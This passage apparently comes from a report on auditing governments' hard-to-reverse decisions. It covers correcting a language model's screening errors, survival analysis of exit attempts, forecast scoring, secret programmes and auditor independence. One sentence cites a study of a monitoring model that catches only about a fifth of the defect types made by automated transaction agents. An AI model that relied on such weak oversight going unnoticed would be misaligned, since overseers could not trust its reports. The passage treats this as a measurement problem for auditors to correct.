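If the model's answers replace the reviewers' answers, its mistakes go straight into the result. Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of locked-in decisions that the model correctly flags, and specificity is the share of other decisions that it correctly passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share that the model flags combines correct flags and false alarms:

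share flagged = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model flags 12% of another set of 2,000 decisions, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is then

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

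That is about 187 decisions. The model has caught 149 of them, missed 37 or 38, and raised 91 false alarms.

The corrected share is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. If the auditors had measured specificity on 100 harmless decisions and the model had passed 95, the true specificity could plausibly be from about 0.89 to 0.98. With the same 12% flagged, the corrected share could then be as low as 1% or as high as 13%. False alarms matter most when what is being counted is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would make about half of the model's positive labels wrong.

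A language model with low sensitivity may report almost no problems whether there are few or many. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines one such model, which checks the work of automated transaction agents and detects only about a fifth of the types of defect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a model barely distinguishes good cases from bad, because the denominator is then small.

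That paper also considers PPI++, a method that avoids dividing by a small number. People review a random sample of the list, and the auditors adjust the result for the difference between the model's flag rates in the sample and on the full list. They weight this adjustment to reduce the variance. Suppose people find lock-in in 8% of 200 random decisions, while the model flags 10% of the same 200 and 12% of the full list. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 10) = 9%. If the model is useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the human result.

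Both methods need people to check the model on the kinds of documents the audit covers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. In tests it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. The researchers recalculated their result 10,000 times, slightly varying the papers and error rates, so that the published range reflected uncertainty in both. But none of the test pairs came from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for those pairs. Auditors would make a similar assumption if they tested a model on software contracts and then used it on emergency decrees. They could avoid this by having people check a random sample from every group of documents.

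### Checking the forecasts later

A finding of lock-in is partly a forecast, because reviewers are judging what would happen if a government tried to leave. Auditors can test some of these forecasts by returning to the same decisions every year.

Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, suits this work because it can include arrangements that have not yet ended. Auditors should measure from a government's first attempt to end an arrangement, such as an order or a bill. Measuring from the original decision would mix arrangements that nobody could end with those that nobody wanted to end. For Claude at the Pentagon, the duration measured this way was 220 days.

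Suppose governments try to end ten of the sampled arrangements. Three end within a year. Two of the other attempts are only a year old, so nobody knows how they will go. The remaining five attempts enter a second year, and two of those arrangements end during it. The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way of handling incomplete cases, multiplies the share that survived each year among those the auditors could observe:

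7/10 × 3/5 = 42%

Ignoring the two recent attempts would give three out of eight, or 38%, while counting them as if they had already lasted two years would give 50%. The method assumes that the recent attempts will go much like the older ones. If a minister gives up because leaving proved too hard, the auditors should record that the arrangement survived rather than treat the case as incomplete.

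The reviewers' probabilities can be scored too. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting survival as 1 and an exit as 0, so lower is better. A reviewer who gave a decision an 80% chance of surviving scores 0.04 if it survives and 0.64 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so if reviewers cannot beat that over many decisions, their forecasts add nothing, however detailed their reports. Reviewers should forecast survival over two and five years as well as ten, so that some forecasts can be scored within a few years.

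Collecting enough results will take time. The example audit found 32 locked-in decisions. If governments try to end a tenth of them in the next five years, there will be about three tests. Several audit offices using the same definition could pool their cases to get more tests. Governments will also tend to attempt the exits that look easiest, so the results will probably make lock-in look weaker than it is.

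Repeated audits also show whether lock-in is becoming more common. GAO recommends keeping part of the sample each time and replacing the rest. The US employment survey, for example, interviewed households for four months, left them alone for eight, and interviewed them for another four. Following the same units measures change more accurately, while adding new ones keeps the sample up to date and spreads the burden of taking part. New decisions are also useful in a lock-in audit because officials may take special care of an arrangement once they know auditors will return to it.

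### Secret programmes and rare extremes

Official registers usually leave out classified contracts and secret surveillance, so a sample drawn from them has no chance of including these decisions. GAO's *Using Probability Nonprobability and Certainty Samples* classes a sample as "nonprobability" if some units have no chance, or an unknown chance, of being selected. An estimate from public registers can therefore be sound for the decisions listed there, but it does not cover the secret ones. If there were 50 secret programmes, the best estimate of 116 could become anything from 116 to 166, before allowing for sampling error.

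A better solution is for an inspector with security clearance to draw a sample from a classified list by the same method and publish only the totals. The Justice Department's audit of FBI surveillance applications showed that an inspector can report error counts without revealing the cases. If even the inspector cannot obtain a complete list, the inspector has to choose cases by hand. GAO's *Selecting a Sample of Nongeneralizable Cases* (2014) advises auditors to use criteria that follow directly from their question. The results would then describe only the chosen programmes.

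Random sampling is also a bad way to find one extreme decision. In the example, a harmless-looking decree that lets a minister monitor judges has only a 1 in 16 chance of selection if nobody has flagged it. The estimate of total harm would also be unreliable. If the decree does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary locked-in decision, the audit will usually miss it and count none of that harm. If the audit does select it, it will multiply the harm by 16 and count the decree as 16,000 ordinary decisions. The estimate would be right on average over many samples, but a government draws only one.

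Auditors should therefore look for such decisions separately, using tips from staff, journalists and campaigners. Any they find before the draw belong in the take-all group. They should report any they find later alongside the estimate, because adding those to the sample would mean the chances of selection were no longer known. The published result should also show how serious each locked-in case is, because a count of 116 gives a parking system the same weight as a power to monitor judges.

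### Who carries out the audit

Even if a ministry runs all these steps correctly, outsiders may not believe the result. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders do not see internal audits of AI as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. They also report that poor record-keeping is a major obstacle to external audits. Internal staff may know where the missing records are, so an external auditor will need their help but should not let them choose the files.

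Even without interfering in the draw, the ministry could influence the result by deciding what goes on the list, which decisions count as large, or how certain a reviewer must be before calling a decision locked in. An independent auditor should make those choices and publish them before the draw. QAWG's *Assessing Audit Sampling* (2021), from a quality-assurance group of US inspectors general, sets out good practice for documenting a sample and having others check it. The auditor should also avoid screening documents with a supplier's model if that supplier's contracts are on the list, or at least have people check a larger share of those contracts.

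National audit offices are the obvious candidates to run the audit, since many already have the right to see government records. But an auditor is itself a correction mechanism, and a government that has weakened its courts may have weakened its audit office too. In that case, the audit will be least reliable in the countries where lock-in is most dangerous. If the auditors publish the list they sampled from, the sampling program and the random seed, outsiders can repeat the draw. A university or a foreign audit office could also recheck a random subset of the files. Neither safeguard helps if the government refuses access to the files, but the auditors can at least publish which departments refused and how often.
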